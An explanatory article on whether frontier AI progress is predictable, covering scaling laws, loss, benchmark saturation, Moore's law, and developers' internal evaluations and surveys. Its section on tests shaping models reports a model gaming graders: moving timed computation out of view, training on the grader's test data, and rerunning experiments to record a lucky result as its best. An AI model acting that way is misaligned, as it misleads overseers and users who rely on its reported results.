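# How predictable is the improvement of frontier AI models? What developers track internally, and the trend it shows

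## What does it mean to say that AI progress is predictable?

Frontier models are AI models at or near the highest level of general capability for their time. A few companies build most of them, and the companies often overtake one another. Late in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a public scorecard, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Developers test each new model on a large set of tasks and compare its scores with those of earlier models. Many people who follow these scores call the improvement predictable, and some compare it with Moore's law, the long, regular growth in the number of components on a computer chip.

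AI progress can be "predictable" in at least four senses, and it may be predictable in some but not others. Telling these senses apart requires some knowledge of how developers make a model.

### How developers make a model

A large language model is a neural network with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given some text, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The parameters start out random. In pretraining, the developer runs a huge body of text through the network and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unusually open account of one family of models, lists its pretraining data as web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual data, including about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text.

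Pretraining produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to practical applications. Post-training makes it useful. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on examples of good answers, followed by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the well-graded behaviour more likely. For the largest K2-Horizon model, with 375 billion parameters, fine-tuning took 8.6 days and reinforcement learning took 4.7. Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) points out that pretraining typically uses short texts and contains almost no records of a model working through a task with tools. Midtraining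 supplies longer texts and more of these records.

The recipe is the full set of choices developers make about training, including the network's architecture, the data, the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the learning schedule and the reinforcement learning tasks. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). An ablation is an experiment that adds or removes one change to the recipe while the rest stays fixed. A change that lets a developer reach the same performance with half the compute has a compute multiplier of two.

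Two kinds of measurement tell a developer how good the result is. The simpler one is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed. Lower is better, and the text should be one that the model did not see in training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, uses the name log-perplexity for the same quantity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most other techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining, so that loss is the thing to track. The figures in his post, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* relays them, put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5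 gave the right token a probability of about 37% (a geometric mean) and GPT-4 about 40%. That looks like very little. Yet OpenAI associates the higher loss with fluent conversation and the lower one with productive step-by-step reasoning.

The other kind of measurement is the evaluation, or benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests whether a model can repair real software. Evaluations are closer to what people want from a model, but they become saturated, meaning that scores get so high that they no longer distinguish one model from another. Danny Hernandez, who measured AI progress at OpenAI and later worked at Anthropic, said in Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023) that the field needed a new evaluation every one to two years because models kept solving the old ones.

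A model generation is, loosely, the group of models that a developer builds on one round of pretraining or releases under one version number. Developers rarely design a generation from scratch. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a small-scale example of the usual procedure. The developer already had one model, M.1, and made the smaller XS.2 by revising the data, some of the architecture and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate that engineers choose before a run). It reused the post-training recipe with new hyperparameters and minor fixes to the data, and someone outside the core post-training team could run the early stages. The K2-Horizon developers, however, changed their post-training recipe more than any other part of the process between model sizes, to fit what each model could already do.

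### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls AI progress predictable may be making any of these claims:

(a) A developer can compute the loss of a large training run from small runs.

(b) A developer can compute, before the run, the model's score on a given evaluation.

(c) The general level of the best models rises at a steady rate over calendar time.

(d) A developer can tell beforehand which change to the recipe will help.

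The claims about loss and calendar time are the easiest to confuse, since both produce smooth curves. A forecast of loss uses a scaling law, a formula fitted to the results of small training runs, to predict the loss for a given training recipe and amount of compute. A calendar forecast uses only the date, so it implicitly depends on how much money companies will raise, how many chips they will get and what ideas their researchers will have.

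The trend in loss over time can change without counting against forecasts from small runs, and OpenAI's models are an example. The company published the loss of 13 of them, measured on held-out text from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. OpenAI attributes the change mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, which means that the inputs to the formula changed.

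Loss over time is also a poor measure of models' overall capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same data as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. He credits OpenAI's progress in that period almost entirely to post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He notes that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. But if his reading is right, the loss curve barely reflected the improvement users saw over those years.

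In 2023, Hernandez distinguished between a single evaluation and the general level. He said that a plot of the loss, or of a big average of benchmarks, is "beautiful and straight", while the curves for individual benchmarks are noisy and much harder to extend. Pachocki concedes something similar about particular abilities, writing that it was not obvious beforehand that they would appear at the levels of loss where they did.

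On changes to the recipe, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment called OctoThinker, which applied the same reinforcement learning recipe to models from two open families, Qwen and Llama. Qwen's reasoning improved strongly, and Llama's did not improve at all. A decent explanation is that Qwen had seen a lot of worked reasoning in midtraining and already tended to correct itself, so reinforcement learning had something to amplify, but that explanation came only after the experiment. Mistakes in a recipe can also go unnoticed. Hernandez's example is Chinchilla, the 2022 result that developers had been training their models on too little data for their size. The setting had been wrong across the field for several years, and he put the compute multiplier from correcting it at perhaps three or four.

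Developers can often find out which recipe change helps by running a small experiment, even when they could not have predicted the result beforehand. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* sought to choose midtraining data by measuring the base model alone, which would have taken little compute, but those measurements did not correlate reliably with results after post-training. It instead gave the candidates a short, fixed round of fine-tuning and then compared them.

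### An invented launch

Suppose a company called Alder leads the field and releases one model each January. Its last three models averaged 29, 41 and 53 points over five evaluations, so extending the straight line through those scores gives about 65 for Alder 4.

Alder's engineers first train six small models with the new recipe, each on less than a hundredth of the planned compute. They fit a curve to the six losses and compute 0.84 for the full run. The full run ends at 0.84. They also extend the small models' scores on each evaluation, and here they do badly:

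| Evaluation | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 70 | 91 |
| Spreadsheet work | 60 | 46 |
| Software repair | 65 | 62 |
| Science questions | 75 | 77 |
| Long documents | 55 | 48 |
| Average | 65 | 64.8 |

The team's main hope for Alder 4 was a new collection of software tasks for reinforcement learning. The collection helped a good deal in ablations on small models but had no effect on Alder 4. Most of the unexpected improvement in mathematics occurred because an engineer had, for an unrelated reason, raised the limit on how long the model may reason before it answers.

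Alder's loss forecast was exact and its models are still on the line, even though it misjudged mathematics by 21 points and bet on the wrong change. The errors in the table cancel only because the numbers were invented that way, and real errors may not cancel. The example still shows that the total can be steady even when the developer keeps being surprised.

Which of these claims matters depends on who is asking. An investor may need only the average. Someone deciding whether Alder 4 is safe to release needs to know about a specific ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and a straight line through an average is nearly useless for predicting that. OpenAI faces this problem with its next models. Pachocki expects new capabilities to appear as loss enters the 0.68 to 0.70 range, and says that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

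### What Moore's law says

The comparison with chips is about calendar time, and people tend to quote Moore's law loosely. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, then director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, started from a cost curve. Putting more components on one chip makes each component cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. The number of components that gives the lowest cost per component, which Moore called the "complexity for minimum component costs", was about 50 in 1965. He observed that it had grown by "roughly a factor of two per year" and expected the rate to stay nearly constant for at least ten years, which would bring the number to 65,000 by 1975.

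Moore had little evidence for his trend line, which he drew through five points from 1959 to 1964, according to Computer History Museum's *1965*. One component in 1959, doubled every year for sixteen years, gives 65,536, which is the forecast.

Ten years later the doubling had held, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, separated the growth since 1959 into its sources. Larger chips accounted for a factor of about 20, and finer lines and spacings for about 32. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but the annual doubling required about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to better design of circuits and devices. He thought this last source was nearly exhausted and could contribute at most another factor of four, while the other two would continue. He therefore forecast that growth would slow to a doubling about every two years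 by the end of the decade; the popular figure of 18 months appears in neither paper.

What carries over to AI, if the comparison is right, is a regular outcome over time that many unlike engineering steps produce. Growing a chip's area and sharpening its lines are different problems with different solutions, and the sum of the work still made a fairly straight line on a logarithmic scale. The comparison doesn't say that any one step was foreseeable. Nor does it say that the rate is permanent, since Moore himself halved it. (Why chips kept to the line at all is a separate matter; the Computer History Museum, for one, calls the law a self-fulfilling prophecy.)

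General capability has no unit that anyone can count, unlike the components Moore counted, so a rise that looks steady on one scale may look like a speed-up on another. In the interview *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Hernandez called AI progress one of the fuzzier things he had ever tried to measure.

### An early search for an algorithmic counterpart

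Shortly before he said this, Hernandez and Tom Brown, both then at OpenAI, had looked for an equivalent of Moore's law in algorithms and presented the result in a post called "AI and Efficiency". The result is dated, since it concerns image classifiers from before the era of large language models, but the idea behind it is still in use.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) held performance fixed and measured how much the compute needed to reach it fell. The baseline was AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the modern interest in deep learning. On a standard image test, the correct label was among AlexNet's top five guesses 79.1% of the time. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks until each matched that accuracy, and counted the operations this took. By 2019 it took 44 times less compute than AlexNet had needed, which means the requirement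 had halved about every 16 months. They wrote that Moore's law gave only a factor of 11 over the same period. That figure uses the revised law, under which seven years of doubling every two years give a factor of about 11, whereas the 1965 rate of doubling every year would have given 128.

The improvements behind the 44-fold gain differed from one another as much as those behind Moore's law. GoogLeNet, an early successor to AlexNet, needed 11 times fewer passes through the data, but each pass took more than twice as much compute. A later network, ShuffleNet, saved the most by reducing the compute needed for each pass. Hernandez and Brown credited the total gain to five kinds of improvement, from sparser connections to automated search for architectures, but could not say how much each had contributed. They warned that such gains may combine in ways that are hard to predict. When they removed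 batch normalization from a ShuffleNet, the network failed to learn anything.

The factor is less certain than it looks. If AlexNet's training had stopped after 62 passes through the data instead of 90, it would have lost almost no accuracy, and the factor would have been 30. The rate also varied by task, and in machine translation the compute needed fell 61-fold in three years. Hernandez and Brown had only a few data points on a few tasks, all of which had seen large progress, and they left open whether an algorithmic Moore's law exists.

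## What do developers measure while they build a model?

Roughly in order, developers track a model's loss during pretraining, test successive snapshots, run a large private set of evaluations after post-training, and finally try the model on the company's own work and ask the staff what they think of it. The early measurements are easy to make and precise, but they reveal little about what the model will be good for. Later measurements get closer to what people care about but are much less precise.

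Anthropic describes nearly all of these steps in its system cards, the long documents it publishes with its models. OpenAI has been open about loss. These disclosures don't show whether Google DeepMind or Meta track the same things internally.

### Loss on text the model has not seen

While pretraining runs, engineers regularly compute the loss on text and code kept out of the training data. They use it to decide whether to let the run continue, go back to an earlier saved copy and change a setting, or stop. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model that April, describes a small incident in which the loss served as a check on whether a run had finished. The model told a user that it had, and the user doubted it. The model had mistaken the target number of tokens for the number processed so far, and the loss was also too high for a finished run.

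Loss is only comparable between models if they split text into tokens the same way. Suppose one model splits a passage into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 225. A second model gives the whole passage exactly the same probability but splits it into 200 longer tokens. Its loss is 225/200, or about 1.13, so it looks 25% worse although it predicts the passage equally well. The usual remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes:

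$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L}{\ln 2}\cdot\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}$$

where $L$ is the loss per token. This doesn't help with the choice of text, though. A developer that adds more code to the training data will see a lower loss on code even if the model has improved at nothing else. If copies of the held-out text have slipped into the training data, the loss will also fall because the model has memorized them. And the average gives every token the same weight, whether it is a closing bracket that any model would predict or the one number on which a proof depends.

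### Snapshots

Developers test snapshots, which are copies of a model's parameters saved during training, to track its progress and prepare for what it may be able to do. Early signs in the training of Mythos Preview suggested that it would be very capable in general, so Anthropic, for the first time, held a 24-hour review of a model's behaviour before opening it to wide internal use. Staff got the first early version on 24 February, six weeks before its system card came out.

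A snapshot is a different model from the one the company eventually releases, and it can be weaker or stronger. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that a review before internal use has to rely mostly or entirely on evidence from older snapshots. His *Fable and Mythos 5.2* mentions that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested an early version of one Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the version the company released.

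Anthropic also trains "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safeguards, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one model with stricter and looser safeguards. In their *System Card* (2026), Anthropic says it suspects that some scientific weaknesses were worse in the helpful-only version its testers used. Tests of a helpful-only version may therefore understate the model's full ability.

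### The private suite

Developers run their largest set of tests after post-training. Anthropic tracks hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and combines them into an index of general capability called the AECI. Private tests are useful because their answers are not on the internet. For one biology test, Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished RNA sequences, and the model had to predict how well each would function and then design better ones. Dyno had already given the task to 57 people from the field. On average, Mythos Preview beat three quarters of them at both parts but did not beat the best person at either.

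Developers use these results when deciding on release and safeguards, most clearly in computer security. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark, in all ten attempts at each. A perfect score shows only that the test is too easy, so Anthropic relied more on tests with real software. In one of these, the model is given 50 groups of crashes in an old version of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working attack, with five attempts for each group. Mythos Preview did far better than earlier models. Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive work because of its abilities in computer security.

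Even a realistic test can measure something narrower than its name suggests. When Anthropic read the Firefox transcripts, it found that almost every successful attempt relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash the model had started from. Anthropic removed those bugs and ran the test again. Mythos Preview still scored highest, but a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored higher than before. Anthropic guesses that Sonnet had identified the two bugs as promising and wasted its attempts on them, then explored more alternatives once they were gone.

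Scores also depend on the harness (or scaffold), the software that gives the model its tools and passes its commands to a computer. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% on that benchmark of software tasks in a plain command-line harness and 54.7% in OpenAI's own Codex harness. OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Switching to Codex raised the score of the smallest version of GPT-5.4 by almost 15 points. GPT-5.4 scores 4.3 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 by the companies' own figures, but 6.2 points lower when both use the plain harness. The plain harness may suit OpenAI's models badly, and no harness is obviously neutral.

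The same problem can distort comparisons between one company's old and new models. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context (the text a model can take into account at once), even if they could handle a million. It had to retest the earlier Opus 4.6 before it could compare the two models.

Outsiders mostly see this suite secondhand. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR also had ten business days with the model and ran a few tests, but its assessment relied primarily on what Anthropic supplied. For a larger METR study published in November 2026, Anthropic provided scores for unreleased models, its own estimates of progress and interviews with researchers, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid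 Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company's many redactions make METR's work harder to check.

### Research tasks that became too easy

One part of the private suite tested whether models could do AI research. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic must determine whether a model could replace its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. It gave models well-defined research problems and matched some scores to the hours of skilled human work needed to reach them. The main results on Mythos Preview's card were:

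| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level program for AI chips | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× = 40 hours |
| Forecasting a time series (error; lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | 5.3 = 40 hours |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5× | 34× | 51.9× | 4× = 4–8 hours |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 | 12 = 4 hours |
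| Writing a compiler for a new language | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% | 90% = 40 hours |
| A second internal suite | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Anthropic used these tests to rule out that a model could replace a research team. A model that can't match a week of human work on a tidy problem surely can't do so, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can, because real research problems are seldom tidy and seldom come with a score. Once models passed, Anthropic could no longer use the suite to rule out that ability. It calls the suite saturated, although the compiler score was still well below the 40-hour mark. In April it published the results only for comparison with older models, and by September it had stopped running the tests.

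The table also shows how uneven progress is on individual tasks. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor on three of the six: the chip program, the forecast and the compiler. On the chip program, changing the scaffold made a bigger difference than moving to a new model. An experimental scaffold raised Opus 4.6's speed-up from 190 to 427, more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard scaffold.

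### CoBench and the company's own work

To replace tests that had become too easy, Anthropic turned to problems from its own history. Its internal evaluation CoBench works like this:

1. Anthropic takes a problem that its engineers once had and whose root cause they eventually found. (It might be a training job that kept crashing after a harmless-looking change to the code.)
2. It gives the model the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents as they stood at a past moment, when the answer was not yet in them.
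3. The model searches this material and proposes a root cause.
4. A grading model compares the proposal with the cause that the engineers found, using a rubric.

Anthropic thinks a model that could completely replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and potentially much more. A lower score is therefore evidence that a model could not fully replace them. Scoring above 85% would not prove that it could, because finding the cause of a fault is only one part of a researcher's job, and in the test someone else has already noticed the fault and judged it worth pursuing.

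The scores so far are well below that. In Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), as Mowshowitz relays it, Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, its successor Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and an unreleased system called Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic left out the problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably, so its score understates how much of the original set it can solve. Suppose Anthropic had started with 100 problems and dropped 40 for that reason. A score of 55% on the remaining 60 would be 33 problems, so Mythos Preview could solve about 73 of the original 100. The filter also puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage against the other models, because it removes problems based only on Mythos Preview's successes, yet Mythos 5 still scored lower.

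CoBench scores don't always match users' impressions of the models, either. On a slightly larger set of problems, Mythos 5.1 scored a little below Claude Opus 5, yet Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more useful for this kind of work. One possible reason is that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations for the same token budget. It is hard to know whether to trust the score or the impression, because the score could be an artefact of the test and people may overrate a model they have just received.

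Anthropic gives more weight to everyday use than to any score. It concluded that Mythos Preview could not replace its researchers mainly because staff had used the model extensively and it did not seem close. The April card gives examples of the failures behind this judgement. When asked to write a technical tutorial, the model made four factual errors, some of which remained after explicit requests to check the facts. When asked whether Anthropic's programming interface accepts two user messages in a row, it gave two confident, contradictory answers before the user told it to try, which settled the question immediately. Benchmarks with a clear final score rarely catch such failures. But the examples don't show how often the failures happen, and Anthropic chose them because they were representative and easy to share.

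Later models have improved on some of this, but the conclusion is the same. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, still describes the model as far from a substitute for the company's scientists and engineers.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic also surveys its staff. In April 2026 it asked 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of qualifying after three months of work on its scaffolding. Their complaints included poor judgement about what is worth doing, weak verification, and trouble managing vague tasks that last a week. Anthropic took the results as consistent with its view that the model was not a replacement. It suspected the numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model.

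That suspicion deserves some scepticism, because METR had examined the survey for the previous model, Opus 4.6, and found it a poor instrument. That survey had 16 respondents and was the main basis for Anthropic's determination. METR's most serious complaint, in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was that the lowest probability a respondent could give for the model becoming a replacement within three months was "<50% chance". Someone who thought it nearly impossible and someone who put it at 45% would have ticked the same box, so the answers gave little support for calling the risk very low, as Anthropic wanted to do.

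The survey's wording also favored answers that implied less risk. Its introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and a heading over the key question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Five people nevertheless gave answers that implied more risk. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

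METR also doubts that people can judge such things accurately, because of its own randomized trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely for other reasons. METR had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research.

Companies ultimately use judgement to decide how to act on these measurements. Mowshowitz dismissively describes Anthropic's process as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes". Anthropic's own account of the Mythos Preview decision is similar. Its Responsible Scaling Officer made a qualitative judgement, and the company admits that the basis for it is hard to show to outsiders.

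### When the tests shape the model

A developer that tracks the same tests for years will, deliberately or not, build models that are good at those tests. This weakens the assumption made so far that a score measures the model's ability.

Once a benchmark is public, its questions and answers spread to websites, and developers' crawlers collect them as training data for the next model. The model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers filter their data and keep some tests secret, but if engineers keep the changes to the training recipe that raise the score on a secret test, the recipe gradually adapts to that test even though no model has trained on its questions.

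Developers can also train a model directly on tasks like those in a test. METR ran Mythos 5.1 on a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It did markedly better than Anthropic's earlier models, and METR thought it plausible, but had no proof, that Anthropic had specifically optimized the training for similar tasks. But on two other tests, which called for open-ended research and conceptual argument, the model was still below expert level.

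Such training makes a score misleading only for some uses. A model that has practised making training runs faster really can make them faster, which is useful to an AI company, but it is a mistake to treat its score as a sign of general research ability. Tests that look nothing like the practised task are the best check of that broader ability, and METR's two other tests served that purpose here.

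Finally, a model can get a high score without doing the task. Anthropic found two new cases of this when it ran its research tasks on Mythos Preview. In one, the task was to speed up language model training, and the grader timed a single function call. The model moved all the relevant computation into another function that ran outside the timed part, so the timed call only looked up the finished result. In the other, a forecasting task, the model found the grader's test data and trained its forecasting model on it. Anthropic checks its transcripts for cheating automatically. It excluded the runs that failed validation, and people reviewed every top-scoring run by hand.

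This is harder to catch in ordinary work, where nobody reviews every top score. While optimizing a program for a user, Mythos Preview ran about 160 extra experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It named many of these experiments "grind". It recorded a stray reading of 7.473 microseconds as a new best, even though it had written in its notes that the stable median was about 7.58.

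## How well can a model's performance be predicted before it is trained?

A developer can run its full set of evaluations only after paying for the training run, so it tries to forecast the model's performance from smaller runs. These forecasts work very well for loss and unevenly for scores on particular evaluations. For reinforcement learning, researchers have so far tested them only on short extrapolations. It is harder still to predict whether people will find the model useful, and nobody has a formula for doing so.

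### Loss

If a developer trains larger and larger models with the same recipe, the loss falls along a smooth curve. The usual formula for it is

$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the compute and $E$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that the developer fits to the small runs. $E$ is the irreducible loss. It is there because text is not fully predictable, and even a perfect model could not know what name a novelist will choose for the next character. The rest, $aC^{-b}$, is the reducible loss, which shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

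Suppose that $E$ is 1.7, $b$ is 0.05, and the reducible loss is 1.00 at $10^{20}$ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible loss by $10^{-0.05}$, or about 0.89. After four such increases, at $10^{24}$ FLOP, the reducible loss is 0.63, so the forecast is 2.33. If the small runs had suggested a $b$ of 0.055, the forecast would have been 2.30. A 10% error in the exponent therefore moves the forecast by only about 1%, which is part of why loss forecasts look impressive. The error is larger in terms of compute, because getting from 2.33 to 2.30 on the original curve takes about 2.5 times as much compute.

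Small runs also can't determine $E$ very well, but a forecast over four orders of magnitude of compute can be good even if the constants behind it are wrong. A curve with $E$ at 1.5 and $b$ at 0.0424 can match the original to within about 0.001 at $10^{18}$, $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP, and it gives 2.31 at $10^{24}$. The two curves have different floors, so they would eventually separate.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues made such curves a standard tool in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that loss follows a power law in model size, amount of data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. They concluded that developers should train very large models on relatively little data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) overturned that advice with more than 400 training runs, which showed that model size and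 data should grow in equal proportion. Its 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, clearly beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher after training with the same compute on four times as much data. Both groups found regular curves, but a scaling law describes the training recipe used for the small runs, so it can be accurate even when a much better recipe exists.

Fitting scaling laws takes care. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 survey which found that published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that those from small models were unreliable. In its own experiments, though, the laws appeared even in models of a few million parameters when tuning was rigorous. The paper still advises caution in extending them.

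### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

The best-known public forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted the formula above to models trained in the same way as GPT-4 with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, then used the fit to forecast GPT-4's final loss on held-out code from its own codebase. It made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using partial results. In OpenAI's chart, GPT-4's loss falls on the fitted curve, although the text gives no number for the error.

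OpenAI then tried something closer to an ability, using HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. Here the smaller models had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI did not forecast the percentage of problems solved. It used the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, and fitted a power law to its average logarithm:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln(\text{pass rate})\right] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

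*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) derives a very similar law, and the derivation explains why the logarithm helps. To produce a correct answer, the model has to get every token right, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The negative logarithm of a token's probability is just the loss on that token, so the quantity on the left is the total loss on the answer. If the loss on each token falls towards zero along a power law with the same exponent, the total does too. (The derivation assumes that one correct answer is much more likely than the others, which is a stretch for computer programs.)

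The method fails if a small model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI therefore used only problems that every model solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest, sorted the rest into six groups by how hard smaller models found them, and registered its forecasts before training finished. OpenAI charted the results for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group. The forecasts were a real success, but they didn't cover the hardest problems, where a new ability would show up.

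OpenAI also gave an example in which extrapolating from smaller models would have predicted the wrong direction of change. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. One entry, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, even if it turned out badly. Accuracy on this task had been falling as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

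### From loss to scores

Most evaluation scores can't follow a power law indefinitely, because they start at the level of guessing and end at 100%. Developers often forecast the loss on the correct answers, called the task loss, and then convert that into a score.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta forecast the benchmark accuracy of its largest Llama 3 model before training it. Meta trained small models with between $6\times10^{18}$ and $10^{22}$ FLOP and fitted a straight line between compute and task loss on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It then fitted an S-shaped curve between task loss and accuracy, adding its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs. The large model used $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, 3,800 times as much as the largest small run, and did slightly better than forecast. Meta doesn't state the error in figures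 and shows the forecast only for ARC Challenge. A new company would have no older models to add and would have to fit the S-shaped curve to weak models alone.

Meta used the same small runs to choose the model's size. The fitted curve pointed to 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters. The choice didn't need much precision, since Meta found that the loss depends less on the exact balance of model size and data as the compute budget grows.

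Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, are more informative about errors. They forecast the scores of two open models, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens of training data and one with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. For this they trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and with four amounts of data for each size. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two large models. The first step uses the number of parameters $N$ and of tokens $D$ separately, because developers now often train on far more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends, and compute alone doesn't distinguish a small model with a lot of data from a large one with little:

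$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

The second step converts the task loss $L$ into accuracy with an S-shaped curve, fitted separately for each benchmark:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

Over eight multiple-choice benchmarks, the forecasts were off by an average of 3.8 percentage points for the smaller model and 4.2 for the larger one. On four of them, including MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), both forecasts were within two points. The largest error was on ARC Challenge, where the forecast was too low by about 17% of the actual score. Meta had reported its forecasting success on this same benchmark, so a benchmark's predictability seems to depend on the models and the method as well as the questions.

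A small error in the first step can cause a large one in the second. Suppose that accuracy on four-option questions rises from 25% to 100% as the task loss falls, with its midpoint of 62.5% at a loss of 0.80 and a slope constant of 10. If a developer forecasts a loss of 0.85 and the model reaches 0.80, the forecast accuracy is 53%, so a 6% error in the loss produces an error of about nine points in accuracy. Errors in the two steps can also cancel. Bhagia and colleagues left BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, out of their main eight because its results were noisy. When they ran the forecast for the smaller model anyway, the task loss was off by 11.4% and the final accuracy by only 1.8%.

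Developers can partly tell in advance which forecasts to distrust. Bhagia and colleagues took the last ten snapshots of one of their small models and measured how much the task loss varied between them. The final forecast tended to have larger errors on benchmarks where the loss varied more, with a correlation of 0.82. They tested this on only ten benchmarks, but the check takes almost no extra compute.

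The forecasts are also for an easier format than the usual multiple-choice test, in which the model sees all the options and replies with a letter. Models below several billion parameters can't do this, so the models in the ladder would only have guessed. Bhagia and colleagues instead compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of each option.

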